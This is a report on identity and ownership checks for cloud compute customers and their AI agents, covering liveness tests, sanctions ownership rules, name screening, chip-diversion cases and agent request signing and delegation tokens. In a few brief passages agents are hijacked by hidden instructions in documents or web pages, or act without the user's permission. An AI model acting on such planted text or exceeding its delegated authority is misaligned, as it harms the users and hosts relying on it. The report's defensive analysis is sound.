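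Detection models that anyone can download seem to do worse. Das and colleagues tested some on artificially generated identity cards unlike those the models had seen in training, and even the strongest missed more than 25%. In *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) built a public set of invented identity cards, some digitally altered, and found that it was also difficult for leading forgery detectors. Neither result applies directly to commercial products, because vendors can train them on large private collections of real documents.

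For now, errors in non-Latin scripts give hosts another way to spot forged cards. In 200 attempts to edit text on cards with generative models, Das and colleagues got correct characters in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. These errors will probably become less common as the models improve, but better image generation won't help a forger produce a country's digital signature.

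### Generated faces and video

In a presentation attack, an impostor shows the camera something false, such as a mask or a face on a screen. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds the false image directly into the system. Generated video can be used in either attack, so the host needs to check both the face and the source of the video.

Liveness software deals mainly with presentation attacks. Active software requires the applicant to do something, such as turn her head, while passive software only analyses the images. NIST requires software for remote checks to accept fewer than 7% of presentation attacks by impostors.

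The Homeland Security rally tested six active and 12 passive systems. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of the passive systems let enough genuine users through, but only one stopped enough attacks. That system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three of the six active systems stopped enough attacks. One of them accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

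Systems also reject many more genuine users when conditions are worse. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems on 634 paid volunteers in September 2024, using three models of phone. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users, and the researchers set a limit of 3% on the worst phone. Seven systems stayed within that limit in office light with staff to help. Four did when volunteers took their own pictures with an automatic app, and only one did in near darkness. One system that had rejected no genuine users in office light rejected 66% of them in near darkness on one phone.

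The study did not measure how many attacks got through. But false rejections can weaken security too, because a host that turns away many paying customers will be tempted to relax the test or let support staff override it.

Good scores in these tests are weak evidence that software can detect injection attacks. Much detection software for documents looks for the traces that printing and rephotographing leave, but an injected image lacks them, as Das and colleagues explain. Liveness software that relies on signs of a screen or mask probably has a similar weakness. A successful injection may also leave no visible fault, so the host may discover it only by re-examining the recording with better software, which it can do only if it has lawfully kept the evidence. In a survey by Regula, which sells document checks, 62% of cryptocurrency firms said they could fully reconstruct an identity decision,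 compared with 49% of firms in other sectors.

### Borrowed documents

When someone applies with another person's genuine passport, the passport passes validation and the host has to rely on comparing faces. NIST allows face-comparison software to match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons, and to miss a genuine match at most once in 100.

The Homeland Security rally tested 16 comparison systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met all the minimum standards. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's holder, and that only seven systems had acceptable rates in this harder test.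 It is the more relevant test here, since a borrowed passport may well belong to a brother or sister. Shufti, one of the successful vendors, reports 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000, which is twice the rate that NIST allows in general.

Face comparison doesn't help if the real holder takes the check and then hands over the account, because the document is genuine and the live face matches it. The notice that NIST requires doesn't help much either, because someone who sold the use of their identity has good reason not to report it, as a victim of identity theft might.

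The host can at least look for one person who opens many accounts. NIST allows it to compare a new applicant's face with those of all existing customers, provided that no more than one search in 1,000 wrongly finds a match. With 50,000 applicants, that could still mean 50 false alarms, some of them caused by twins. NIST therefore forbids the host to refuse anyone because of a match until a person has reviewed it. The search also misses a group that recruits a different person for each account. Signs of such a group appear later, when supposedly unrelated customers use the same payment card or the person named on an account can't explain what it is for.

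### Accounts taken over later

If a thief takes over Lim's account in June, the host's January check is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the person now logged in. Even an in-person IAL3 check would not have prevented the theft if Lim later typed her password into a fake website.

Protection therefore depends on the authenticator. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* makes phishing resistance mandatory at the highest of its three levels of login security. Security keys and passkeys resist phishing because they work only on the website where the user registered them. They don't protect API keys, so a host should also limit what each API key can be used to order.

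Account recovery needs the same care, because a thief may claim to be Lim and to have lost her security key. If the host kept a biometric sample, as IAL3 requires, it can compare the caller with that sample. Otherwise it may have to repeat the document check. When somebody changes Lim's contact details, the host should also send a warning to the old ones, since a warning sent only to the new ones would go to the thief.

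### Tying an agent to a person

Procurement-7 has no passport or face. ITPro's *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet*, by the product chief of the identity-checking company ComplyCube, points out that an agent therefore fails every biometric check. Giving agents identity cards would not solve the problem, because a passport works only if its holder has one face and can't easily lend it. Larch can run 1,000 copies of procurement-7 and change the instructions of any of them in seconds. An agent can at most point to a person who has passed such a check.

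Agents may already be involved when people sign up. In Regula's survey, 44% of cryptocurrency firms and 31% of other firms reported AI-assisted or automated activity by customers during identity checks. Regula acknowledges this isn't fraud in itself. An agent could reasonably fill in Larch's registration number for Lim, but it could not take the liveness test for her.

The World Economic Forum (2026) has presented a framework called Know Your Agent, named after know-your-customer checks, and several vendors use the name for their products. Sumsub, an identity-checking company, says its service detects automated activity, links it to a verified person and asks that person to take a liveness test at risky moments, such as a large payment or a change in who controls the account. According to Help Net Security's *Sumsub's AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity*, the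 company claims to be the first to do this at scale. The announcement includes no error rates or independent tests.

World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to establish that each is a unique human being. Since March 2026, its AgentKit has let them delegate that proof to an agent (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). The proof does not reveal who the person is, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. A host could use it to allow one free trial per person without collecting passports, but not to find out whether Larch has a parent company in Shenzhen or to find the person after an attack. The proof is also available only from people who have enrolled, and Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that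 World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to do so.

Some developers want a common format so that a host doesn't have to support each vendor's system separately. The identity company Vouched donated a specification for agent identity to an industry group in March 2026, and the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* announced that the group would develop it under a new name. A shared format would make such links easier to read, but a host would still rely on whoever checked the person's identity.

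Even a reliable link to Lim doesn't show that she controls procurement-7. One of Larch's engineers may have rewritten its instructions, or the agent may have followed hidden text in a supplier's document. A liveness test at the time of the order would show that she was at her phone, but to show that she agreed to rent 256 chips for 14 days, the host would also have to display those terms and record her approval. If procurement-7 placed 200 small orders a day, Lim would probably soon start approving them without reading them. She could instead sign a delegation that sets limits in advance, and the host could check each order against it.

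## Checking ownership records and restricted-party lists

The document checks establish that Dana Lim is a real person who can sign for Larch Analytics and that Larch is a registered company, but not who owns it. Whether Larch is free of export restrictions, as it claims, depends largely on its beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever name is on its papers) and on any companies between that person and Larch.

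The host searches company registers for Larch's owners and checks every name it finds against governments' published lists of restricted parties. It also compares the account's payment, address and network data with what Larch has said about itself, and repeats these checks when the records change.

### Tracing the owners

The host can start from the register entry it used to confirm that Larch exists. In Singapore, the public profile of a private company names its registered shareholders. If Larch's only shareholder is a holding company in Luxembourg, the host looks up that company next, and keeps going up the chain until it reaches people, a government, or a listed company with no dominant shareholder. At each step it records the percentage owned, the source and the date.

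The resulting chart should show the beneficial owners, who are people, and the ultimate parent, which is a company. The host needs both because sanctions lists name people as well as companies, and the November 2026 rule on remote access depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

The search often stops early because many registers are closed or incomplete. Delaware, where a large share of American companies are registered, doesn't publish their owners. The United States created a federal database of beneficial owners to fill such gaps, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the country. Only foreign companies that register to do business there must still report, and they don't have to name American owners. Cloud providers couldn't have searched the database anyway, because it was meant for public authorities and banks.

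EU countries keep registers of companies' beneficial owners, which an EU directive had opened to the public. The EU's Court of Justice struck down public access in November 2022 because it intruded too far on privacy. A 2024 directive gave member states until July 2026 to provide access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering. A company can also qualify if it is about to do business with another and wants to avoid a link to money laundering. A host that only wants to comply with American chip controls seems to have a weaker claim.

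An open register can also be wrong. Companies usually report their own owners, and entries can go out of date within months. A nominee, who holds shares on someone else's behalf, may appear as an ordinary shareholder. Britain's open register began requiring identity checks on the people named in it only in November 2025, and those checks confirm that a nominee exists but don't show whose money bought the shares.

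An accurate ownership register can still omit sanctioned owners. European registers generally record only people who own more than 25% of a company or control it in some other way. If three sanctioned brothers each own 20% of a customer, the register may list none of them, but their combined 60% is enough to make the customer restricted under US sanctions.

Hosts therefore have to ask customers directly. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) concludes that exporters cannot comply with an ownership rule of this kind unless foreign customers disclose their owners, up to the ultimate ones. Larch might supply an ownership chart signed by a director and a copy of its shareholder register. The host can compare these with public records and commercial ownership databases, but where official records are closed to the public, it may have only Larch's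 own statements to rely on.

### When ownership makes a customer restricted

Suppose a restricted firm owns 60% of company B, and B owns 60% of Larch. The restricted firm would ultimately receive 36% (0.6 × 0.6) of any dividends Larch paid. By that measure, its stake in Larch is well below half.

The US Treasury counts differently. OFAC, the Treasury office that administers US sanctions, treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it. They can own it directly, or through other companies in which they hold at least 50%. The host can apply this from the top of the chart downwards:

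1. Mark every person and company that is on the sanctions list.
2. For each company below them, add up the shares that marked owners hold.
3. Mark the company if the total is 50% or more.
4. Repeat until there is nobody new to mark.

The restricted firm holds 60% of B, so the host marks B. Because B is now marked and holds 60% of Larch, the host marks Larch too. The host does not multiply the percentages. In OFAC's example, a blocked person owns half of one company, which owns half of another, and the second company is blocked even though the person's share of its profits is only 25%.

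This follows voting power better than multiplication does, since a firm with 60% of B can usually decide how B votes its shares in Larch. But because the limit is sharp, a small change in ownership can change the result. If the restricted firm owned 49% of B, and B owned all of Larch, Larch would pass the check even though the firm would receive 49% of its dividends. The owner of a 60% stake might therefore pass by selling 11% of the company to a friend, while still running it as before.

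Export law took longer to adopt such a rule. The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that the department considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Until 2025, the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, so a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and buy through it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the affiliates rule, extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed companies own 50% or more. In the bureau's example, one listed company owns 35% of Company C and another owns 15%, so C is restricted. Company D is restricted too, because C owns half of it. Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025) confirms that the rule applies through chains of ownership, as the Treasury's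 guidance does.

The affiliates rule took effect on 29 September 2025 but is currently suspended. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) first suspended it for a year from November. According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, the bureau has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, in line with a trade truce between the United States and China, and could extend it again.

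| Test | Who is restricted | What it limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury's 50% rule | Any company in which blocked persons together hold 50% or more, counted down the chain | Almost all dealings by US companies and citizens, including cloud services | In force |
| Commerce's affiliates rule | A foreign company in which listed parties together hold 50% or more, counted the same way | Exports and transfers of controlled goods, software and technology | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |
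| Headquarters test in the November 2026 rule | A company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo | Supplying chips to data centres that give such companies more than 12 million TPP | In force |

Larch's result depends on which restricted firm is at the top of its ownership chain. If that firm is a sanctioned company in Dubai, an American host may not rent Larch any chips, even though Larch passes the headquarters test. If it is a Shenzhen company that appears only on the Entity List, the Treasury's rule doesn't apply. Larch then fails the headquarters test, assuming the Shenzhen company is its ultimate parent, but 256 H100s are still far below the limit. If the affiliates rule returned in January, Larch would also become restricted. That would clearly stop a supplier from shipping Larch a server, but it is less clear that it would stop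 a host from renting one out, because the rule controls exports and transfers rather than services.

A host that relies on one test can also miss customers that fail another. If two listed Chinese companies owned 30% and 20% of Larch, and a Singaporean family owned the other half, the affiliates rule would cover Larch. The headquarters test might not, since neither Chinese company would clearly be its parent. Similarly, a rule that starts at 50% would cover a joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned, but Anthropic's private ban would not, because it applies to companies that are more than 50% Chinese-owned.

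Neither ownership rule covers control without ownership, such as the right to appoint most of the board. But the bureau treats overlapping boards and significant minority stakes as red flags that call for closer investigation. The affiliates rule also added Red Flag 29, which applies when an exporter knows that a listed company holds a stake but can't determine its size. The exporter must then determine the size, find an exception or apply for a licence. The application must explain how the exporter tried to determine the size and why it couldn't.

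Lawyers disagree about whether this duty survives the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says it does, while National Law Review treats Red Flag 29 as something to prepare for by that January date. Either way, a host that finds an Entity List company among Larch's owners would be unwise to stop checking its ownership there, because the data-centre rule already requires the host to look for Chinese ownership.

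### Screening names

The host next checks the names of Larch, its owners and its directors against the restricted-party lists. The US government combines most of its lists in one file, the Consolidated Screening List. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) says the Entity List and the list of military end-users together contain more than 3,000 names, and estimates that the affiliates rule would raise the number of restricted companies well into the tens of thousands. Most of the added companies would not appear on any list, so the host can find them only by screening the owners it has traced.

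Screening software first removes differences that don't matter, such as capital letters, accents and endings like "Ltd". It then scores how similar two names are, for example by counting the letters that must change to turn one into the other. Requiring an exact match is too strict because a single name can have several spellings. The Chinese surname 林 is usually Lin in Mandarin but Lim in Hokkien, a southern Chinese language that many Singaporean families speak. Software that allows one changed letter will match Dana Lim with a listed Dana Lin, but also with a listed Dana Kim, whose surname is unrelated.

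A similarity score cannot match a renamed company to its old name if the two names have nothing in common. The host needs former names and registration numbers to make that match, and a new subsidiary may share neither with its parent.

Loose matching produces many false alarms. Suppose a host has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to restricted parties. Its software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

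1,000 × 90% = 900 correct alarms

999,000 × 1% = 9,990 false alarms

900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) = 8.3%

Only about one alarm in 12 is for a restricted account, even though the software correctly clears 99% of innocent customers. If staff spend ten minutes on each alarm, the 10,890 alarms take 1,815 hours, about a year's work for one person. The software also misses 100 restricted accounts.

The same software does much better on a group with a higher proportion of restricted parties. Suppose the host's 2,000 largest customers include 100 of them.

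| Accounts screened | Restricted | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| The 2,000 largest | 100 | 90 | 19 | 83% |

A host with few investigators should therefore start with alerts about large customers. It can't ignore alerts about small customers, because US sanctions apply to transactions of any size. According to Mondaq, breaches of the Entity List and the sanctions list carry strict liability, so a company can break the law without knowing whom it served, although what it knew affects the penalty.

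When a name match raises an alarm, OFAC advises companies to check first which list the match is on, since lists have different consequences. The host can then compare the date of birth, address or registration number. If the listed Dana Lin was born in 1951 and the passport shows that Dana Lim was born in 1988, the host can clear her and record the reason, so that the next screening doesn't raise the same alarm.

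The 90% rate in this example also applies only if restricted parties use their own names or similar ones. The rate may be close to zero for those that hide behind a nominee or a newly founded company, and better name matching will not raise it much.

### Payment, address and network data

Billing and login records can contradict a customer's ownership documents. Larch claims to be a Singaporean company with a Singaporean client. If a Hong Kong company pays its bills and its administrators always log in from Shenzhen, the host has reason to ask about Larch's owners again. Each fact might have an innocent explanation, since a parent company's finance department may pay all its subsidiaries' bills, and employees travel or use VPNs that disguise their location.

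The same data can link accounts that appear unrelated. The host links any two accounts that share a payment card, device or network address, then examines each connected group as if it were one customer. If account 1 shares a card with account 2, and account 2 shares a device with account 3, all three are in the same group, even though accounts 1 and 3 share nothing directly. A host can discover this way that several orders, each below the TPP limit, come from linked accounts.

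Some shared details are weak evidence that customers are connected. Thousands of strangers may use one office network, and hundreds of companies may have the same registered address because one firm handles their paperwork. The Entity List includes a few such addresses, where the bureau has seen a lot of diversion, but the affiliates rule doesn't extend restrictions to an unlisted company's subsidiaries merely because the company uses one of them. A host can likewise give a detail less weight the more customers share it.

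### Repeating the check

A customer's status can change even if the customer does nothing. A government may add the customer's owner to a restricted-party list overnight, or a suspended rule may take effect again. Hosts therefore need to screen new accounts when they open and rescreen existing accounts whenever a list changes.

Changes of ownership are harder to notice, because a company may not update its register entry for months. National Law Review recommends contracts that require customers to report a change of control and allow the supplier to hold or cancel deliveries. The equivalent for a cloud host is a right to suspend the account. A restricted group that bought Larch to use its clean record will not report the sale, so the host should also watch for signs of one, such as new directors, a new payer or a sudden change in order size.

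### Resellers and the final customer

Ownership records describe the company that signs the contract. If that company resells computing power, the cloud provider may identify all its owners and still not know who uses the chips.

If Larch is a reseller, the host can require it to identify its clients, and can then give each client a separate account and screen them itself. If Larch won't show its client list to the host because they compete, the host could let Larch do the screening and inspect a sample of its records, but the check would then depend on Larch's honesty and care. A front company, which exists to hide the real customer, would supply false records. The host might still detect it from other signs, such as having no staff or website, or placing a first order for exactly the number of chips that somebody else had just been refused.

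### INF Tech's use of chips in Jakarta

There was very little concealment in the best-known reported case of a Chinese company using advanced chips through a foreign host. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, got access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips at a company in Jakarta, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation described by Tom's Hardware.

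Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker. Aivres sold 32 racks of them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million, according to PC Gamer. Fudzilla reports that Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech as the customer.

If that is right, Indosat knew who would use the chips before it owned them. INF Tech was openly based in Shanghai, so Indosat didn't need to trace a hidden owner through a chain of holding companies. INF Tech doesn't seem to have been on the Entity List. Tom's Hardware reports concern that companies on the list might use the same route. No change to INF Tech's own papers would have revealed whether they did.

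Tom's Hardware reports that lawyers described the arrangement as entirely legal. Their view fits the bureau's earlier advice on rented computing power. Under the bureau's new reading of its 2023 rule, Indosat's position would depend on whether INF Tech used more than half of the data centre's computing power. No court is known to have ruled on that reading.

The same arrangement would need a licence under the November rule. National Law Review estimates a rack's TPP at 2,592,000, so 32 racks have a combined TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the limit.

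Aivres's ownership is harder to determine than INF Tech's. PC Gamer reports that Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent. The OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes Aivres as Inspur's own US subsidiary under a new name. On either account, a name search for Inspur would not find Aivres. Even in full force, the affiliates rule would not have restricted Aivres, because it exempts US companies regardless of who owns them. The OECD entry also mentions US federal investigations, which do not establish that anyone broke the law.

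Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), again citing *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a similar but much larger plan by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to use about 36,000 chips in Malaysia. The Southeast Asian firm Aolani Cloud would run them on roughly 500 systems bought from Aivres. If these are racks of the same kind, they total about 1.3 billion TPP, 108 times the new limit. Here too, any host could have identified the reported user, a famous company, from its name.

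### The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic disclosed

The users in the second case hid behind thousands of small accounts. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. They allegedly did this for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

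Distillation is lawful and common, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It alleges that the three companies broke its terms of service and its ban on access from China. Fortune (2026) describes the alleged conduct as a violation of "corporate law", which goes further than Anthropic's post. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its findings but has not published the underlying data, so outsiders can't test them. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar allegation, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

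According to Anthropic, the developers bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude without permission through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The networks also spread their requests across Anthropic's service and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single host could see all of the traffic.

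An ownership search at sign-up would have found little, because the accounts often came through programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, where a customer may have no corporate owner to trace. Most accounts would not have stood out by volume either, since 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages only about 670 each. Anthropic has since tightened verification for those programmes, which should make new accounts harder to create, though a proxy service can still recruit real students.

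Anthropic could learn much more by comparing accounts with one another. It reports that the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Using data attached to the requests, it traced some to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of requests with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

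Some of that evidence existed only after the accounts had been active for a while, but a host can see a shared payment card as soon as the second account uses it. A shared card would not prove fraud, since a university may pay for 300 students with one card, but the host can ask the university to confirm that. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, although by then the accounts had obtained much of what they were after. The disclosure doesn't include the number of innocent customers that Anthropic's detection systems flagged, so readers can't calculate what share of the alarms were correct.

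## Checking an agent that connects from outside

The host may by now know a good deal about Larch Analytics, its owners and Dana Lim, but a request that arrives over the internet under the name procurement-7 could still come from anyone. The host didn't start the program that sent the request, so it can't issue that program a workload identity.

Few hosts can refuse all automated traffic. Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare figures from June showing that bots made 57.4% of all requests for web pages. The host therefore has to work out whose agent is connecting and whether anyone authorised it to place an order.

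### What an agent declares about itself

A web request normally includes a User-Agent header, a line of text in which the sender names its software. The sender can write anything there. A program that copies websites without permission can use the name of OpenAI's crawler to try to get into sites that allow that crawler, and procurement-7 could identify itself as Chrome.

Some agents don't identify themselves. Press Gazette's *Publishers need to fight back following launch of Muse and Dots*, a comment piece that takes the publishers' side, complains that Meta's personal assistant, Muse, sends much of its traffic through an automated browser instead of a declared crawler. It argues that publishers can't tell this traffic from human readers' without expensive technology. One such product, from the fraud-prevention company Seon, recognises 17 named agents and can also identify agents that don't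 declare themselves, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*.

An IP address is harder to fake, because the host sends its reply there and a forger would never receive it. Some operators therefore publish the address ranges that their agents use. But an address belongs to a machine or a network, rather than to a particular agent. If procurement-7 runs on a rented machine, a stranger may have the same address next week. A platform that runs agents for thousands of customers may route all their traffic through a few addresses. The published lists also go out of date, so a host with last month's copy may reject a genuine agent whose address has changed.

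An agent card contains more detail. Operators using Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents, publish the card at a fixed place on their websites. The card for procurement-7 might name Larch as the provider and list "rent computing power" as a skill. A fraudster can copy the whole card to another website and change only the address for replies. If Larch signs the card, it still contains only Larch's description of itself.

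A group at the W3C, the web's main standards body, plans a more detailed format for agents to disclose their models, owners and software versions. It also plans ways to link these disclosures to the environment where the agent runs, including trusted execution environments (hardware that protects code even from the machine's owner). Without such a link, the host's only evidence of which model the agent uses is Larch's own statement.

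### Signing each request

Web Bot Auth replaces the declared name with a digital signature on each request. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare, who announced two early drafts in May 2025, presented it as a way to authenticate crawlers. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. The order from procurement-7 would go through these steps:

1. Larch creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a standard location on its website.
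2. The agent computes a digest of the order, "256 chips, 14 days", and puts it in a header.
3. It writes out the parts of the request that it wants to protect: the host's domain name, the page it is calling, the digest, and a Signature-Agent header that points to Larch's website. It adds the time, 10:00:00, an expiry time of 10:01:00, a nonce and an identifier for the key.
4. It signs this text with Larch's private key and sends the order with two more headers, one listing the signed parts and one containing the signature.
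5. The host follows the Signature-Agent header to Larch's website and fetches the public key. It rebuilds the same text from the request it received and verifies the signature.
6. It computes the digest of the order for itself, and checks that the minute hasn't passed and that it hasn't seen the nonce before.

The agent chooses which parts of a request to sign, and the signature protects only those parts. Early drafts of Web Bot Auth required the signature to cover the host's domain name but not the body of the request. That is enough for a crawler, which only fetches pages. But if an agent signed an order for chips this way, someone could change the number of chips without invalidating the signature.

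| What happens to the order | The signature covers the order's digest | The signature covers only the host's name |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes 256 to 956 on the way | The host rejects it | The host accepts it |
| Somebody resends it at 10:05 | The host rejects it as expired | The host rejects it as expired |
| Somebody resends it at 10:00:30 | The host rejects it if it remembers nonces | The host rejects it if it remembers nonces |
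| Somebody sends it to a different host | That host rejects it | That host rejects it |
| A thief signs a new order with Larch's private key | The host accepts it | The host accepts it |

Encryption already stops most outsiders from reading or changing a request in transit. The risk comes mainly from intermediary companies that decrypt traffic, such as content delivery networks, or from anyone who obtains their logs.

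A short expiry reduces the storage needed to detect replays, because the host can delete a nonce once the signature has expired. A host that receives 5,000 signed requests a second has to store 300,000 nonces if signatures last a minute, and 432 million if they last a day. But the shorter the expiry, the more closely the agent's and host's clocks have to match.

Signature expiry doesn't stop someone who has stolen the key, because he can sign new orders with it. Larch has to notice the theft and remove the public key from its website. Even then, a host that caches keys for an hour may accept the thief's orders for up to another hour. Larch can reduce the risk by keeping the private key in a separate signing service, so that someone who breaks into the agent can't copy it. The intruder could still ask the service to sign orders while he controls the agent.

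Even if the key is safe, the signature only connects the request to a domain, and the host still has to connect the domain to a company. A fraudster can register a domain that differs from Larch's by one hyphen, publish his own key there and produce valid signatures. The host should compare the domain with the one it confirmed when Lim opened the account, and check again if the domain changes hands.

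Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, lets anyone submit one. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the June 2026 version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), which lapses on 28 December unless they renew it. It replaced their earlier draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, which had no formal standing at the IETF. Observer reports that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced in October 2025, already build on Web Bot Auth to help shops distinguish agents from malicious bots.

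### What a signed request leaves open

Biometric Update points out that Web Bot Auth verifies an agent's provider but not whether its user authorised a particular action. The provider may not be the operator either. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for other companies' agents, says Web Bot Auth will let it cryptographically "assert the good intentions" of those agents, but a signature can't establish intentions. If procurement-7 used Browserbase, the host would learn that the request came through Browserbase, and would have to rely on Browserbase to know that Larch was behind it.

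Nor would the signature reveal a swapped model, since the key stays the same.

Not knowing who instructed an agent already causes trouble for companies whose customers use agents. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes an example from a webinar by Indicio, which sells digital credentials. A traveller called Sarah gives a household assistant the login for her frequent-flyer account, and one night it redeems 120,000 miles without her permission. Her husband may have asked about a flight, or somebody may have hijacked the account. The airline knows only that the miles were redeemed with a valid login. A signature from the assistant's provider would identify the company whose software was involved, but not the person who gave the instruction.

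The airlines United and Delta have responded to outside agents in opposite ways. According to the same article, United announced on 11 November that it would block unauthorised ones, after unintended purchases, account changes and misuse of its loyalty scheme. Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible. United's policy also blocks agents that do exactly what their users want. Delta's policy is simpler to run, but a customer whose agent misreads a request bears the loss.

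### Delegation tokens

Delegation gives the host separate evidence of what the user allowed. Most delegation systems build on OAuth, a standard that lets people give one application access to their account on another without sharing their password. The user logs in to an authorisation server and approves the request, and the server issues a token that the application can present to the host.

Larch's client, the university laboratory, could use the same method to show that it wants the chips. The steps below follow OAuth's token exchange standard, which dates from 2020:

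1. The laboratory's purchasing officer logs in to the university's server and allows Larch to rent up to 256 H100s for up to 14 days. The server gives Larch a token.
2. Larch returns that token to the server with proof of procurement-7's identity, and asks for a narrower token that the agent can use.
3. The server checks that the new request falls within the original grant. It issues a token with the laboratory as the subject, procurement-7 as the actor, this host as the only recipient, and an expiry time one hour away.
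4. The agent presents the token with its signed order.

The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token contains only the subject. The host would then treat procurement-7 as the laboratory, and the host's records wouldn't show that an agent had placed the order. A host that wants to trace mistakes should require tokens that name the agent separately as the actor.

The host checks the server's signature on the token, and the token's recipient, expiry time and limits. It should also check that the token contains the public key that verifies the order. Otherwise, someone who steals the token can use it like an API key for the rest of the hour. The host also needs evidence that the server belongs to the university, which it can get from the university's domain or from direct contact.

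An agent could exceed a token's limit by using the token at several hosts. If the laboratory's token allowed 256 chips at any host, Larch could rent 256 from each of three hosts, for a total of 768, and each order would be within the limit. The server can prevent this by issuing each token for a single host and keeping a running total of the chips it has authorized.

Cancellation can also be delayed. If the laboratory withdraws its permission at 10:05, a host that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting it until it expires at 11:00. The host can instead check each token with the server, but then it can't take orders when the server is down, and the server's owner learns about every purchase. The extra query is worthwhile for a large order.

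*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a fuller credential, built on the same standards, combining the agent's identity and properties, its permissions, information about the user, and signatures. It also describes how to turn permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that others can audit. This matters because people rarely think in terms of access rules, and an instruction such as "Get the lab what it needs for the protein project" might allow 256 chips or 2,560.

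*Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), an IETF draft, deals with the same problem by recording the user's original intent. The agent first proposes an operation, and the token that authorises the operation specifies what the agent may do. In a dispute, the laboratory and Larch could compare the proposal with the order.

Tokens also work better for an agent that serves one person than for one that serves a group. Suppose procurement-7 takes instructions in a chat channel that Lim shares with an intern. Lim may spend $500,000 and the intern may not spend anything, but the agent holds one token, issued on Lim's authority. If the intern asks for 64 chips, the host receives a valid token and an order within the token's limits. Only Larch can prevent this, by having the agent check who is asking.

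### When one agent calls another

An agent may hand part of its task to a second agent, which may hand part of that to a third. Each should receive less authority than the one before it.

| Who holds the token | What it allows | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Larch | Rent up to 256 H100s for the laboratory, at any approved host | In 30 days |
| procurement-7 | Rent up to 256 H100s at this host | In one hour |
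| A price-checking agent | Read this host's prices | In five minutes |

If an attacker takes over the price-checking agent through a hidden instruction on a web page, the attacker can only read prices, and only for five minutes. If procurement-7 had passed on its own token instead, the attacker could have rented the chips. The host can enforce the narrower limits only if a server it trusts issued each token, or if each token carries proof that its limits fall within the previous token's limits.

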